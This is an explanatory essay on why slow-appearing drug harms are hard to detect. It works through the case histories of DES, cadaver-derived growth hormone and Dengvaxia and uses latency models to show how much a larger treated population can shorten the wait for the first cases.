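Even when a drug has been on sale for ten years, most of its users may have started recently. Suppose the total number of people who have ever taken it doubles every year. Then half of them started within the past year, because the total a year ago was half as large. The share who started at least k years ago is 1/2ᵏ, so 1/1,024 of them, or about 0.1%, started at least ten years ago.

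| Time since first treatment | Share of everyone ever treated | Number, if 10 million people have been treated |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 50% | 5,000,000 |
| 1 to 2 years | 25% | 2,500,000 |
| 2 to 5 years | 22% | 2,190,000 |
| 5 to 10 years | 3% | 303,000 |
| 10 years or more | 0.1% | 9,800 |

These are the longest possible follow-up times, reached only if someone records every patient's health up to the present. Their average is about 1.4 years. The manufacturer could truthfully report more than 14 million patient-years, but 97% of them would fall in the first five years after treatment.

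If the drug caused harm B, only the roughly 313,000 people past the five-year mark would be at risk. They would have about 310 cases a year, or one for every 32,000 people ever treated. As long as the number of patients kept doubling, that overall rate would stay the same, which might look like a small and stable risk. If doctors then stopped giving the drug to new patients, the number of cases would climb to about 10,000 a year over the next five years, ignoring deaths from other causes. Cases would rise because everyone who had taken the drug would have passed the five-year mark, even though the drug was no more dangerous than before.

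The FDA warns its reviewers that dividing cases by the number of people treated will understate late reactions to a long-term drug if most of those people took it only briefly. Sorting patients by time since first treatment solves part of the problem, since the rate among those past five years would be correct. But only patients who started at least ten years ago can have ten years of follow-up, so recent growth in the number of people treated cannot increase the size of that group.

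### What waiting does not guarantee

Researchers have to wait to observe a late harm, but they can easily wait ten years and learn very little, partly because participants leave. If 5% of the remaining participants left each year, the study of 100,000 people over ten years would record about 340 cases of harm B instead of 500. The estimated rate could also be wrong if people left for reasons related to the harm, a risk that slides from Duke University (2022) list among the challenges of assessing safety.

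The FDA therefore asks companies to find out why each participant left, and considers explanations such as "withdrew consent" or "failed to return" too vague to help. Where late harm is a concern, it recommends following people who have stopped the drug or dropped out of the trial. Many trials do less. Bender and Beckmann report that in a trial of abiraterone, another prostate cancer drug, patients who stopped treatment because their disease had progressed were monitored for harms for only 30 more days.

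Researchers also have to record the right outcome. The FDA's reviewer guidance gives the example of zonisamide, an epilepsy drug. After approving it, the agency learned that the company's laboratory database contained no measurements of blood bicarbonate. Zonisamide turned out to be associated with metabolic acidosis, a build-up of acid that such measurements could have revealed earlier. Longer follow-up without the test would not have helped much.

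Finally, researchers need a comparison group to detect most late harms, because cancer and heart disease become more common as participants age. Suppose harm B were an illness that already affected two untreated people in 1,000 each year. Among 100,000 people followed for ten years, there would be about 2,500 cases with the drug and 2,000 without it. Researchers who followed only treated people could not tell that 500 of the cases were extra. The same problem arises if they give the drug to the placebo group after the first year, because they then have no untreated group for comparison, even if they follow everyone for another nine years.

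## What happened when many people were treated before a late harm appeared?

The time between a treatment's first use and the discovery of a late harm has two parts. The *biological delay* is the time the harm takes to appear after treatment. The *recognition delay* lasts from the first detectable cases until someone connects them with the treatment. Better surveillance and analysis can shorten only the recognition delay.

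The two delays differed greatly for diethylstilbestrol (a hormone given in pregnancy), growth hormone from human corpses, and the dengue vaccine Dengvaxia. These cases are well documented because the treatments hurt people, so they can show how a late harm unfolds but not how often treatments cause one.

### Diethylstilbestrol

Diethylstilbestrol (DES), the first synthetic oestrogen, was created in 1938. Doctors gave it to pregnant women from the 1940s because they believed it prevented miscarriage. The FDA approved that use in 1947, according to UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* (2018), and some advertisements recommended the drug for every pregnancy. Nobody knows exactly how many women took it. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates of 2 to 4 million. *Diethylstilbestrol* (2012), from the World Health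 Organization's cancer agency, IARC, cites 5 to 10 million Americans, including the children whose mothers took it.

In one well-designed early trial, Dieckmann and colleagues compared 840 pregnant women who took DES with 806 who took identical placebo tablets (*Does the Administration of Diethylstilbestrol during Pregnancy have Therapeutic Value?*, 1953). The drug did not reduce miscarriages, premature births or infant deaths. George Smith, who had helped devise the dosing schedule, said in the published discussion that he wished he had given his own control patients a placebo. Doctors nevertheless kept prescribing DES for another 18 years.

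The trial's published figures also contained evidence of an early harm. *Dangers of diethylstilboestrol*, a reanalysis from 1978, concluded that DES had significantly increased miscarriages, premature births and deaths of newborns. Those events had all happened by the time the trial ended, so the 25-year delay before the reanalysis was entirely in recognizing the harm.

Doctors stopped giving DES to pregnant women because it caused cancer in some of their daughters. In 1966, doctors in Boston began to see young women with clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a tumour previously known in older women. One patient's mother said she had taken DES while pregnant and wondered if it mattered. In 1971, Arthur Herbst and colleagues compared eight young women who had vaginal cancer with 32 matched controls. Seven of the patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the controls' mothers had.

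Eight patients were enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. Each patient and her four controls form a group of five. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the one mother who took it in a group would be the patient's mother one time in five. The chance of this in all seven groups where only one mother took DES is 1/5⁷, or about 1 in 78,000. A second study that year, using the New York State Cancer Registry, found that all five patients' mothers had taken synthetic oestrogens, compared with none of the eight controls' mothers. In late 1971, the FDA issued a bulletin against prescribing DES in pregnancy.

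#### The biological delay

*Clear cell adenocarcinoma and the current status of DES-exposed females* (1981) describes an international registry of more than 400 women with the cancer, all born after 1940. Those with a link to DES were 7 to 30 years old at diagnosis, with a peak at about 19. A girl born in 1947, when the FDA approved DES to prevent miscarriage, turned 19 in 1966, the year the Boston doctors began to see cases.

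The registry's age range also shows how censoring can mislead. A later analysis of registry cases up to 2014, cited by White and colleagues, found a second, smaller peak at age 42. Nobody could have seen that peak in 1981, because no woman born after 1940 had yet turned 42.

The risk is still uncertain at older ages. White and colleagues used American cancer registries to compare women born from 1947 to 1971 with women born earlier. At ages 60 to 64, they counted 112 cases where they expected 62. But they didn't know which women's mothers had taken DES, so some other difference between the generations could explain part of the excess.

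*Cancer risk after in utero exposure to diethylstilbestrol* (Boekel, Verloop and colleagues, 2025) had better information on exposure. It followed 12,249 Dutch women whose mothers had taken the drug and found that vaginal cancer was still about eight times as common as expected at ages 60 to 69, though the confidence interval was very wide, from 1 to 30 times. The finding came more than 80 years after the drug was invented, and the women had only recently reached those ages.

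#### The recognition delay

About five years passed between the first cases in Boston and the 1971 study. The true delay was probably longer, because some cases went unnoticed elsewhere. California's tumour registry, which covered about a third of the state's cancers, showed a rise in vaginal cancer among girls aged 10 to 19 between 1950 and 1969. But *Stilbesterol exposure possibly linked to cancers of the testis*, a summary of the 1972 review that reported the rise, also lists increases in several other cancers in the same age group, including prostate and bladder cancer. An analyst who noticed these increases in 1965 would have had little reason to suspect a drug that the girls' mothers had taken.

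Pathologists also mislabelled many of the tumours. In *Clear cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix*, Horwitz, Viscoli and colleagues (1988) asked experts to re-examine tissue from young women in Connecticut whose vaginal and cervical cancers had been recorded as other types. The state's registry had listed ten cases of clear-cell cancer, and the experts found another ten. Correct diagnosis could therefore have about doubled the number of registered cases without any more women taking DES.

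Faster recognition might have spared relatively few people, because DES had already become less popular. IARC cites a review of 51,000 pregnancies at 12 American hospitals from 1959 to 1965. At ten of them, only 0.06% of pregnant women took the drug. If that share applied to the roughly 3.5 million American births a year in the late 1960s, about 10,000 pregnancies would have been exposed to DES during the five-year delay. The real number could be much higher, since the share at one Boston hospital was 1.5%. Stopping in 1953, when the placebo-controlled trial found no benefit, would probably have protected many more people, and it would not have required knowing about the cancer.

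#### Would more people have helped?

From 1975, researchers enrolled 338 daughters of women in the DES group of the Dieckmann trial. These were 83% of the daughters born alive, so there were about 407 in all. IARC puts the risk of clear-cell cancer for daughters exposed to DES at 1.6 per 1,000 by the age of 39. At that rate, the expected number of cases among the 407 is about 0.65, and the chance of seeing at least one is slightly below 50%.

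A trial 20 times as large would probably have included about 13 cases. But women joined the trial in 1951 and 1952, so most of their daughters turned 19 between 1970 and 1972. Even if researchers had examined every daughter regularly, most of those cases would have appeared no earlier than Herbst's study. Some patients fell ill much younger, so a larger group might have produced a first case sooner. How much sooner depends on how the delay between exposure and illness varies.

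Other harms were common enough to detect in the original trial, but only once the daughters had grown up. *Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed In Utero to Diethylstilbestrol* (Hoover, Hyer and colleagues, 2011) combined three long-running studies, with 4,653 women whose mothers had taken diethylstilbestrol and 1,927 whose mothers had not. The table gives the estimated share affected by age 45 for the reproductive outcomes and by age 55 for breast cancer.

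| Harm to the daughter | Mother took DES | Mother did not | When it can first appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility | 33.3% | 15.5% | When she tries to conceive |
| Premature delivery, among women who gave birth | 53.3% | 17.8% | At her first delivery |
| Ectopic pregnancy, among women who became pregnant | 14.6% | 2.9% | In her first pregnancy |
| Menopause before 45 | 5.1% | 1.7% | In adulthood |
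| Breast cancer at 40 or older | 3.9% | 2.2% | At 40, by definition |

The difference in premature delivery is so large that fewer than 50 mothers in each group would usually be enough to show it. Dieckmann's trial had about eight times that many daughters in each group. It lacked only the time for those daughters to have children, and enrolling a million more pregnant women in 1951 would not have made that happen any sooner.

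Any tendency to difficult pregnancies that daughters inherited is unlikely to explain most of the difference, even though their mothers often took DES because of an earlier miscarriage or bleeding. Hoover and colleagues included daughters from the placebo-controlled trial, and the associations were similar in all three studies except for ectopic pregnancy, where they varied in size.

A larger population did help researchers measure the risk of breast cancer in the mothers. IARC describes two early analyses of the mothers in the Dieckmann trial, one showing no increase and the other showing 2.2 times the expected rate. Later researchers combined these mothers with a larger group and estimated that DES raised the rate by about 25%. Measuring such a modest increase in a common cancer took both many cases and decades of follow-up.

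The evidence on breast cancer in the daughters conflicts. Hoover and colleagues estimated an 82% higher hazard from the age of 40, with a confidence interval of 4% to 218%. In a Dutch study, Boekel and colleagues found no increase compared with either the general population or sisters born from pregnancies without DES. Hoover's estimate came from 82 cases, while the Dutch study had far more women whose mothers took the drug, so its result deserves considerable weight. Studying more people would make the disagreement easier to settle, as long as researchers could still find them and establish what their mothers took.

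Even the well-known risk of clear-cell cancer is uncertain in size, because the estimate of 1.6 per 1,000 comes from only four cases. If 2 million American women took DES, they would have had about a million daughters, and at that rate about 1,600 of the daughters would have developed the cancer by age 39. The international registry had only about 700 patients by 2014, and not all of their mothers had taken the drug. The registry may have missed many patients, the risk may be lower than estimated, or fewer women may have taken DES.

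### Growth hormone from human pituitaries

Children whose bodies make too little growth hormone remain very short without treatment. Before manufacturers could make the hormone synthetically, the only effective source was the human pituitary, a small gland at the base of the brain. According to *National Hormone & Pituitary Program (NHPP)*, a history from NIDDK, the American research institute for diabetes and related diseases, a government programme supplied the hormone from 1963 to 1985, and doctors used it to treat nearly 7,700 children.

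Some of the glands came from people infected with Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal brain disease that causes no symptoms for a long time after infection. Manufacturers extracted the hormone from many glands at once, so one infected gland could contaminate a whole batch.

Between late February and early April 1985, American health officials learned that three people who had received pituitary-derived growth hormone as children had died of what looked like CJD. Autopsies had confirmed the diagnosis in two of them by the time CDC's *Fatal Degenerative Neurologic Disease in Patients Who Received Pituitary-Derived Human Growth Hormone* reported the deaths. The programme supplying the hormone immediately stopped distribution and began a study to trace and follow the recipients.

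#### Years of incubation

*Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in pituitary growth hormone recipients in the United States* (1991) gives early results for 6,284 recipients. Seven had confirmed CJD, all among the nearly 700 who had started treatment before 1970. The average incubation period was about 15 years from the midpoint of treatment, and only 10% of the recipients had been followed for that long.

Dividing seven cases by all 6,284 recipients gives a risk of about 1 in 900. Among those who started before 1970, the risk was about 1 in 100. Most of the others had started too recently to show whether their risk was lower. Including them diluted the overall figure, as one would expect when a harm appears late and more people keep starting treatment.

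The count continued to rise. A later government summary, *National Hormone and Pituitary Program*, lists 26 American cases, along with figures from other countries:

| Country | People treated | Cases of CJD | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,700 | 26 | 1 in 296 |
| England | 1,848 | 38 | 1 in 49 |
| France | 1,700 | 89 | 1 in 19 |

Cases continued to appear after that count. *Iatrogenic Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease, Final Assessment* (Brown, Brandel and colleagues, 2012) reported 226 cases worldwide linked to growth hormone. Incubation periods averaged 17 years and ranged from 5 to 42. A ten-year study of children who all started treatment at the same time would therefore have detected only the cases with the shortest incubation periods.

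None of the 26 Americans had started treatment after 1977, when a laboratory added a new purification step. This suggests that purification removed most or all of the risk, but it took years to be confident of that. In 1985, a child who had started in 1978 had been followed for only seven years, so the absence of CJD would have been weak evidence of safety. By the summary's count in October 2005, even children who started in 1985 could have been followed for 20 years.

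#### Would more children have helped?

Doctors probably recognised the problem quickly once the first patients fell ill. CJD is very rare in young adults, so three deaths were enough to raise the alarm, and a central programme had supplied all three patients. Doctors may still have missed earlier cases. Six of the seven patients in the 1991 study first had trouble with balance and coordination, rather than the mental changes that usually come first in CJD. The seventh died before showing any symptoms of the disease.

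Better surveillance in the early 1980s might therefore have brought the warning some months sooner, or perhaps a few years sooner if doctors had missed an earlier death. It could not have found cases in the late 1960s, because the infected children were still incubating the disease. Roughly nine in ten of the recipients in the 1991 study started treatment in 1970 or later, many of them before any warning would have been likely.

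If ten times as many children had received equally contaminated hormone in the 1960s, there would have been about ten times as many cases and deaths. The first case might have appeared sooner, but the average incubation period would have stayed the same.

The number of people treated in a country was also a poor guide to how many cases would eventually appear there. France treated fewer than a quarter as many people as the United States but had more than three times as many cases. Contamination of the hormone presumably mattered much more than the number of recipients. Children treated from the same batch also shared its risk, whereas the rule of three assumes that each person's risk is independent. Treating a thousand children from one clean batch would have provided little information about the next batch.

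Follow-up of the growth hormone recipients also revealed 59 deaths from adrenal crisis, more than twice the number of CJD cases, according to *Study of Growth Hormone Treatment & Creutzfeldt-Jacob Disease Underscores Need for Prevention* from NICHD, the American child health institute. Adrenal crisis can occur in people whose pituitary also fails to make other hormones, and doctors can prevent these deaths if they recognize and treat the problem promptly. Closer monitoring could have saved some of these patients even if doctors did not know how long CJD takes to incubate.

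### Dengvaxia

Dengue is a viral disease spread by mosquitoes. The virus has four types, and a second infection with a different type is more likely to be severe than the first. The leading explanation is that antibodies left by the first infection can help the new virus enter cells. A vaccine can create a similar problem in a child who has never had dengue, because the child's first natural infection may then behave like a second one. This harm can appear long after vaccination, because it occurs only once a mosquito infects the child.

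Sanofi Pasteur tested its dengue vaccine, Dengvaxia, in two trials that began in 2011. One enrolled 10,275 children aged 2 to 14 in Asia, and the other enrolled 20,869 aged 9 to 16 in Latin America. Two-thirds of the children received the vaccine, in three doses over a year. During the first two years, vaccinated children had much less dengue than the controls.

The results changed for the youngest children in the third year. For children who joined the Asian trial at ages 2 to 5, *Efficacy and Long-Term Safety of a Dengue Vaccine in Regions of Endemic Disease* (Hadinegoro, Arredondo-García and colleagues, 2015) reports 15 hospital admissions for confirmed dengue among 1,636 vaccinated children and one among 813 controls. If the vaccine had no effect, a split at least this unfavourable to it would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time. The researchers looked at several age groups, so this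 result alone was not conclusive.

Among children aged nine or older in the trials, those vaccinated were admitted to hospital at about half the rate of the control group in the third year. Sanofi therefore sought approval only for people aged nine and over, and regulators in several countries agreed. They treated the risk as a matter of age, but young children are also less likely to have had dengue before, and the age groups alone could not show whether age or previous infection mattered.

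In April 2016, the Philippines began vaccinating schoolchildren aged nine and over against dengue. More than 800,000 received at least one dose. Some scientists, including the researcher Scott Halstead, warned that year that the vaccine might endanger children of any age who had never been infected.

#### The reanalysis

To test that idea, researchers needed to know which children had had dengue before vaccination, but they had taken blood beforehand from only a minority of participants. After vaccination, an ordinary antibody test could not tell vaccinated children from previously infected ones. In *Effect of Dengue Serostatus on Dengue Vaccine Safety and Efficacy*, Sridhar, Luedtke and colleagues (2018) therefore tested blood samples taken after the third dose for antibodies to NS1, a dengue protein that the vaccine does not contain. They used the results to estimate who had been infected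 before vaccination.

The table shows the share of children admitted to hospital with confirmed dengue over five years.

| Earlier infection and age | Vaccinated | Controls | Difference per 1,000 children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never infected, 2 to 16 | 3.06% | 1.87% | 12 more |
| Never infected, 9 to 16 | 1.57% | 1.09% | 5 more |
| Previously infected, 2 to 16 | 0.75% | 2.47% | 17 fewer |
| Previously infected, 9 to 16 | 0.38% | 1.88% | 15 fewer |

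The increase among never-infected children aged 9 to 16 could have been due to chance, since the confidence interval for the hazard ratio ran from 0.74 to 2.68. Across all ages, the increase was statistically significant. Sanofi announced the findings in November 2017, and the Philippine government suspended its programme within days.

Based on the estimates for ages 9 to 16, the vaccine would still prevent more hospital admissions overall than it caused wherever more than about a quarter of children had already had dengue. But it would lower the risk of admission only for those previously infected children and raise it for the others.

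#### Would more children have helped?

A larger trial could have made the excess among the youngest children clearer in the third year. It would have been much less useful in the first two years, when the vaccine was still reducing dengue in that age group.

The Philippine campaign contributed almost nothing to the discovery despite its size. It had run for about 20 months when it stopped, so none of the children had reached the third year after their first dose. The trials had roughly 21,000 vaccinated children, or about one for every 40 vaccinated in the campaign. They provided much more useful evidence because they had started five years earlier and had a control group.

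More participants could have made the age rule look safer. Among children aged nine and over, the average effect was good because most had already had dengue. A trial ten times as large would have measured that average more precisely, but researchers would still have needed to separate the children by earlier infection to see that it combined a benefit for some with a likely harm for others.

Better analysis could have explained the third-year cases much sooner. They had appeared by 2014 but were not explained until late 2017. If researchers had taken blood from every child before the first dose, they could have compared the two groups as soon as the third-year results arrived, possibly before the Philippine campaign began.

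### Why recognition was faster in one case

The three harms took different lengths of time to recognise, partly because their background rates differed. CJD in a young adult was so unusual that a few deaths prompted an investigation. Clear-cell cancer was also very rare in young women, but pathologists could mistake it for another tumour. Severe dengue was common in the countries that used Dengvaxia, so even a careful doctor could not have noticed the extra cases while treating individual patients.

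How easily a patient could be linked to the treatment also mattered. Growth hormone recipients had received the injections themselves, from a programme that supplied doctors directly. The young women with clear-cell cancer had never taken DES; their mothers had, and the records were in the mothers' files from two decades earlier. A health system that linked prescriptions in pregnancy to children's later diagnoses could have tested the connection without waiting for a mother to suggest it.

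| | DES and clear-cell cancer | Growth hormone and CJD | Dengvaxia and severe dengue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People treated | 2 to 4 million American women | About 7,700 American children | About 21,000 children in trials and over 800,000 in the Philippines |
| Biological delay | Most often about 19 years | About 15 years on average | Clear excess in the third year |
| Recognition delay | At least 5 years | Probably months | About 3 years |
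| Best chance of faster recognition | Linked records and expert review of tumours | Earlier investigation of neurological deaths | Blood samples before vaccination |

For DES, 24 years passed between the FDA's approval for preventing miscarriage and the 1971 warning. Recognizing the Boston cases immediately would have shortened that period by about five years. For growth hormone, immediate recognition might have shortened a 22-year period by less than a year. Faster analysis could have helped most with Dengvaxia, because the harm took only a few years to appear and roughly half of the time between the first trial doses and the announcement passed after the cases had occurred.

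## How much earlier can a larger population show the first cases of a slow harm?

If more people had been treated with DES or growth hormone, the first cases of harm would probably have appeared sooner, because latency varies from person to person. This is a serious argument for treating more people at once. But the wait for the first cases usually shrinks far more slowly than the population grows. How much it shrinks depends on the earliest part of the latency curve, where there is the least data.

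### Why some people fall ill early

On 17 March 1914, 93 people caught typhoid from spaghetti at a church dinner in Hanford, California. Their symptoms began 3 to 29 days later, most often after 6. In *Evolutionary dynamics of incubation periods*, Ottino-Loffler, Scott and Strogatz (2017) use the outbreak to introduce a pattern that the epidemiologist Philip Sartwell noticed in 1950. For diseases as different as measles, polio and the common cold, incubation periods roughly follow a *lognormal distribution*, meaning the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. Later work found about the same shape, on a scale of years, for bladder cancer and radiation-induced leukaemia.

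Sartwell described each disease with a median incubation period and a *dispersion factor*. *Incubation periods of viral gastroenteritis* explains that about two-thirds of cases begin between the median divided by this factor and the median multiplied by it. With a median of 20 years and a factor of 1.5, two-thirds of cases would appear between about 13 and 30 years. Ottino-Loffler and colleagues report that the factor is usually between 1.1 and 1.5 for human diseases.

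The time to onset can vary this way even if patients do not differ from one another. When researchers injected the same dose and strain of polio virus into the brains of hundreds of monkeys, the time to paralysis still varied in the same way. Ottino-Loffler and colleagues show with a mathematical model that random differences in how invading cells spread could be enough to cause the variation.

### The first case among many

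Suppose a hypothetical drug causes a harm with a median latency of 20 years. Among 100 people who will eventually develop it, the first case should appear at about the time 1% of cases are expected. On a bell curve, 1% of cases lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the median. With a dispersion factor of 1.5, the first case should therefore appear at about 20 × 1.5^(−2.33), or 7.8 years.

| People who will eventually be harmed | First case, dispersion 1.1 | First case, dispersion 1.3 | First case, dispersion 1.5 |
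|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.0 years | 10.9 years | 7.8 years |
| 10,000 | 14.0 years | 7.5 years | 4.4 years |
| 1,000,000 | 12.7 years | 5.7 years | 2.9 years |

In the last column, the first hundredfold increase brings the first case forward by 3.4 years, and the second by another 1.5. The rows give the number of people harmed rather than treated, so if the drug harms one person in 1,000, the million cases in the bottom row require a billion patients. When the first of those cases appears, the other 999,999 people who will be harmed have already had the treatment.

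These early times also depend on a part of the curve that almost nobody has observed. Ottino-Loffler and colleagues favour a different curve, the *Gumbel distribution*, but find it hard to distinguish from a lognormal when they fit both to the same data. Yet a Gumbel curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the lognormal in the last column would put the first of 10,000 cases at 1.7 years instead of 4.4. Among a million cases, it would put about nine before the treatment, which is impossible.

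A single case is rarely enough for a warning. Among 10,000 eventual cases with a dispersion factor of 1.5, the tenth should appear at about 5.7 years. The wait can be much longer if untreated people get the same illness. Suppose 10 million people take a drug that will eventually make 10,000 of them ill, and 10 in every 10,000 people get the same illness each year anyway. When the drug causes its first case at 4.4 years, there will already have been about 44,000 cases from other causes. Researchers comparing total cases with those in an untreated group of equal size would have to wait about 13 years for an 80% chance of detecting the excess. A test that gave more weight to later years could cut that to about 11 years.

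### When the hazard keeps rising

Many cancers become more common with age. In *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis*, Armitage and Doll (1954) examined cancer death rates in England and Wales at ages 25 to 74. For cancers of the stomach, pancreas and several other organs, the rate rose with roughly the sixth power of age, so doubling a person's age multiplied the rate by about 64.

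They explained this by supposing that a cell becomes cancerous only after about seven separate changes in a fixed order. Each change is rare, so the chance that a given one has happened by age t is roughly proportional to t. The chance that the first six have all happened is then roughly proportional to t^6, and because the seventh follows at a constant rate, the cancer rate also rises as t^6. With m stages, the rate rises as t^(m−1).

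Armitage and Doll did not claim to have proved that there were seven stages. They pointed out that coronary thrombosis and gastric ulcers also increase steeply with age, and doubted that all these diseases shared a mechanism. But whatever causes the curve, its shape is enough to work out how a larger population would affect the wait for the first cases.

Let the extra hazard t years after treatment be b × t^k, where b sets its size and k how steeply it rises. If n people start treatment together, the expected number of extra cases by time t is the area under this curve multiplied by n:

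extra cases = n × b × t^(k+1) / (k+1)

If the illness never occurs without the drug, a fixed number of cases will be enough to raise the alarm. Keeping the left side fixed and solving for t gives

t ∝ n^(−1/(k+1))

Now suppose untreated people also get the illness, at a constant rate. The number of ordinary cases grows in proportion to n × t, and chance variation grows with the square root of that. Dividing the extra cases by the chance variation gives a quantity proportional to n^(1/2) × t^(k+1/2). This ratio has to reach a fixed level for detection, so

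t ∝ n^(−1/(2k+1))

The table shows what these formulas imply for halving the wait.

| How the extra hazard changes | People needed to halve the wait, no background cases | People needed to halve the wait, with background cases |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (k = 0) | 2 times as many | 2 times as many |
| In proportion to time (k = 1) | 4 times as many | 8 times as many |
| With the cube of time (k = 3) | 16 times as many | 128 times as many |
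| With the fifth power (k = 5) | 64 times as many | 2,048 times as many |

Weighting later years more heavily would reduce the wait somewhat, but it would not change these multiples.

In the seven-stage model, the value of k depends on which change the treatment causes. A brief treatment that causes the first change leaves six more to occur, and the extra hazard rises as the fifth power of time since treatment. If it causes the sixth change, only the last remains, so the extra hazard begins almost at once and stays constant. A large population would therefore reveal the harm quickly if the treatment caused the sixth change, but very slowly if it caused the first. Researchers might not know which change the treatment causes before any cases have appeared.

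### Asbestos as a test of the curves

Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, is a good test of these curves because it is very rare in people never exposed to asbestos. Asbestos is not a medical treatment, but employment records often show when a worker's exposure began.

Peto, Seidman and Selikoff (1982), in *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers*, found that the mesothelioma death rate among North American insulation workers rose with time since first exposure, raised to the power of about 3.2. They preferred to describe the power as between 3 and 4, to avoid false precision. Age at first exposure made little or no difference. The formula predicted too many deaths in the first 15 years. A curve that stays at zero for ten years and then rises as (t − 10)², where t is years since first exposure, fitted that period better and later periods equally well.

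In *Malignant mesotheliomas in former miners and millers of crocidolite at Wittenoom* (2012), Berry, Reid and colleagues followed 6,908 people who had worked at the Wittenoom asbestos mine and mill in Western Australia between 1943 and 1966. By the end of 2008, 329 had developed mesothelioma, an average of 35.4 years after starting work. The shortest time to diagnosis was 12 years and 9 months, and the shortest time to death was 13 years and 5 months.

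The next table compares the curves for this workforce. The lognormal curve is fitted to the published latencies, which give a dispersion factor of about 1.3. The second curve uses the hazard Peto and colleagues estimated from early data on the same miners, and the third is scaled to match the second at 30 years. The results are rough because they ignore deaths from other causes and workers who lost contact.

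| Curve | Predicted first case, 6,908 workers | Predicted first case, 1,000 times as many workers |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal (diagnoses) | 16.0 years | 9.8 years |
| t^3.2 (deaths) | 9.3 years | 1.8 years |
| (t − 10)² (deaths) | 14.0 years | 10.4 years |

The lagged curve comes closest to the date of the real first death. The lognormal curve puts it about three years too late, and the simple power curve puts it four years too early. With a thousand times as many workers, the simple power curve predicts a first death in under two years, while the other two still predict about ten. An argument for mass exposure based on the simple power curve would therefore depend on the early years, where that curve fits worst.

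Other distributions cause similar problems. *Disease Latency according to Asbestos Exposure Characteristics* describes mesothelioma latencies in South Korea as normally distributed, with a mean of 33.7 years and a standard deviation of 13.8. Taken literally, that distribution would put about seven in every 1,000 cases before the patient was first exposed to asbestos.

Early cases are also a poor guide to the eventual total. Researchers used the 84 mesothelioma deaths recorded among Wittenoom men by 1986 to predict the total by 2008. Three of their models, which made different assumptions about a waiting period and how quickly the lungs clear asbestos, gave 297, 371 and 509. The actual number was 302, but nobody could have known in 1986 which model to trust.

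### A floor under the wait

If a harm has a minimum latency L, the formula for an illness with no background cases becomes

t = L + A × n^(−1/(k+1))

where A depends on the size of the hazard and on how many cases are enough for a warning. A larger population shortens only the second part. For the Wittenoom workers, the lagged curve gives ten years plus about four. Multiplying the workforce by 1,000 cuts the four years to about five months and leaves the ten unchanged.

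The true minimum latency is hard to establish. *Minimum Latency & Types or Categories of Cancer* (Howard, 2012) cites a review of 1,105 mesothelioma cases in which the shortest latency was 11 years and 96% of diagnoses came at least 20 years after first exposure. A larger set of cases might include a shorter latency, so if the records are correct, the observed minimum is an upper bound on the true one.

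Howard set minimum cancer latencies for a US health programme that covers people exposed to dust from the September 11 attacks. A cancer that appears sooner after exposure than the minimum does not qualify.

| Cancer | Minimum latency used by the programme |
|---|---|
| Mesothelioma | 11 years |
| Most other solid cancers | 4 years |
| Thyroid cancer | 2.5 years |
| Leukaemias and lymphomas | 0.4 years |

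The figure for mesothelioma comes from observed cases. The other three come from models of radiation risk, and Howard chose low values to avoid excluding patients unfairly. He also warns that research on minimum latency is scarce. The table is therefore weak evidence about biology, but it suggests that a huge population might reveal a drug-induced leukaemia within a year or so and would be much less likely to reveal a solid tumour that soon.

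### Limits on numbers

Suppose a harm has no background cases, its hazard rises as the cube of time, and it would take ten years to detect in a million patients. Even treating all of the roughly eight billion people alive would shorten that only to about 13 months, assuming no minimum latency. If there were background cases and a trial with a million people in each group needed ten years, one with four billion in each would need about three.

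No real drug could come close to those numbers. If 50 million people had the disease it treats, and half of them went untreated for comparison, the ten years would fall to a little over six. Even that assumes all 25 million patients started treatment at the same time.

Researchers looking for an unknown harm also have to check many diagnoses. If they tested 1,000 and accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, a harmless drug would produce about 50 false alarms. A standard correction divides the 5% by 1,000. To keep an 80% chance of finding a real harm, researchers would then need about three times as many people, or about 17% more time if the hazard rises as the cube of time. The extra time is modest because the hazard grows so quickly.

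### When silence is reassuring

In the commentary *Bad Drugs Get Pulled Fast*, the writer Cremieux argues more broadly that a long period of wide use without a warning is evidence that a drug does not severely harm a large share of its users. People vary in how they respond to a drug, so if it were going to cause such harm, some would fall ill early. With millions of users, even a small fraction would mean many cases, which trials, doctors' reports and medical records should reveal.

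This reasoning is sound when early cases are likely to occur and be noticed. Suppose a million people have taken a drug and been observed for five years, and someone suspects that it will eventually injure 10% of them, with a median latency of 20 years. If the dispersion factor is 1.5, about 31 people should already be ill. If doctors would recognize one case in ten, the chance that they would have noticed none is only about 4%. So if no cases have been noticed, someone who had put the chance of such a harm at one in ten should lower it to about one in 200.

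But with a dispersion factor of 1.2, almost nobody would be ill by year five, so the suspicion should stay at one in ten. The same is true if the minimum latency is longer than five years. If the harm were an illness that already affected one person in 1,000 each year, the 31 extra cases would be too few to notice among about 5,000 ordinary ones.

Cremieux illustrates the argument with 10,000 computer fans, whose failures over 18 months imply an average life of more than 15 years. That calculation assumes the failure rate stays roughly constant. Cremieux says in a footnote that the assumption is not critical, but without it, the records cannot rule out a part that wears out in year six. One reader made a similar objection about smoking. If 1,000 people smoke for a year and 50 people smoke for 20 years, each group contributes 1,000 person-years. Peto and colleagues report that lung cancer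 rates in continuing smokers rise as about the fourth or fifth power of years of smoking. Using the fourth power, the 50 long-term smokers would have about 160,000 times as many lung cancers caused by smoking as the 1,000 one-year smokers.

Cremieux acknowledges that long-latency harms call for continued follow-up, but argues that they would not be both common and severe. The stronger claim is that no drug has ever severely harmed most of its users long afterward. DES and growth hormone do not contradict this, because neither severely harmed most of the people who took it. But a drug that gave one user in 20 a fatal disease after 15 years would not contradict it either.

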